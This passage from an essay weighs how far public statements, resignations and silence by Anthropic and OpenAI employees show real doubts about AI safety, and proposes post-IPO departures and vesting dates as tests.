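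An employee risks the most when she says that her own company recently did something wrong. Such statements are better evidence of how freely Anthropic employees speak than general warnings about AI, which they can give at little risk.

### Discounting the people who leave

The views of people who leave a company should be discounted too. Only people who disagree with a company resign from it in protest, so their unanimity is little evidence of what their remaining colleagues think. Someone who has given up a good job also has a reason to keep believing that it was necessary, just as a colleague who stayed has a reason to believe that staying was right. The same caution applies to Zarkesh's letter.

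Resigning can bring rewards too. Coxon became famous, and he addressed the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public. Kokotajlo now leads a nonprofit. But each man's decision should be judged by what he could have expected when he made it. Coxon could hardly have expected 100 million people to read his post. Newton, who writes about AI companies for a living, admits that the post made little impression on him at first, because people had left Anthropic over safety before. One researcher, distressed by the pace of progress, had quit in February to study for a poetry degree and attracted only modest attention.

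Fame may be a stronger motive for resigning from now on. The next researcher to resign will know how much attention Coxon received and can expect some herself. Her resignation will therefore be slightly weaker evidence of sincerity than his was, even if she gives up as much money.

### The silence of those who stay

Two public replies don't show whether few or many of Anthropic's roughly 5,000 employees agreed with Coxon, because we don't know what share of those who agreed were willing to say so. If one in a hundred was, two replies would suggest that about 200 employees agreed with him, or 4% of the staff. If only one in a thousand was, the figure would be about 2,000, or 40%.

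Staying in the job is slightly more informative than staying quiet, because a person who thought the work was plainly wrong would be more likely to leave. But an employee might also stay to do safety research, to finish paying for a house, or because she hasn't made up her mind. Coxon worked at the two companies for three years before he resigned.

Departures are stronger evidence when they come from a small group that knows the subject well. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites Kokotajlo as saying that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months in 2024. He was one of those who left, so he isn't neutral, but a count of former colleagues is easy to check. So many departures are hard to explain by a few people's unusual temperaments. They are still better evidence against OpenAI than against AI companies in general,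 since some people who leave one AI company over safety join another, as Coxon did.

### Will departures after the flotation be a useful test?

Palazzolo published *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. If employees with doubts about the company have been staying for the money, some of them should leave once they have it.

The timing is promising because the company set the dates in advance and they are unrelated to safety news. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that employees, former employees and other insiders who weren't founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first trading day. Restrictions on selling further blocks of shares, not all of them owned by employees, end on four dates between 15 December and 2 February. The largest block, 1.7 billion shares, can be sold after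 the company reports its results for 2026.

But restrictions on selling don't require a doubter with vested shares to stay at Anthropic, since former employees face them too. The restrictions do give her a reason to avoid lowering the share price, but it's a weak one, because Coxon's posts didn't stop the company's valuation from rising.

A flotation also leads people to leave for reasons unrelated to doubt, such as retiring, starting companies or giving their money away. Researchers should look at the proportion of leavers who criticise the company, not the number who leave. If 250 people left in the six months before the spring and 5 criticised the company, the rate would be 2%. If 500 left in the next six months and 10 criticised it, the rate would be the same. If 50 of the 500 criticised it, the rate would have risen to 10%, and money would be a plausible reason why they hadn't spoken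 earlier. Researchers would need to check whether criticism from people leaving OpenAI rose as well, since bad news about AI in general would affect both companies.

Vesting dates offer a clearer comparison. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI told its staff in December 2025 that it was ending its own six-month wait for shares. A researcher who loses faith in OpenAI after four months no longer has that reason to stay for two more. If safety resignations cluster just after the six-month mark at Anthropic but not at OpenAI, Anthropic's doubters have probably been waiting for their shares. Few people resign over safety so soon after joining, though, so collecting enough cases could take years.

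If few people spoke out in the spring, their silence would be harder to interpret. It might mean that money had never kept many people from voicing doubts, or that those with doubts were still held back by unvested shares, friends at the company or a promise not to criticise it. Anthropic and OpenAI could rule out the last possibility now by stating publicly that no former employee is bound by such a promise, including a mutual one.
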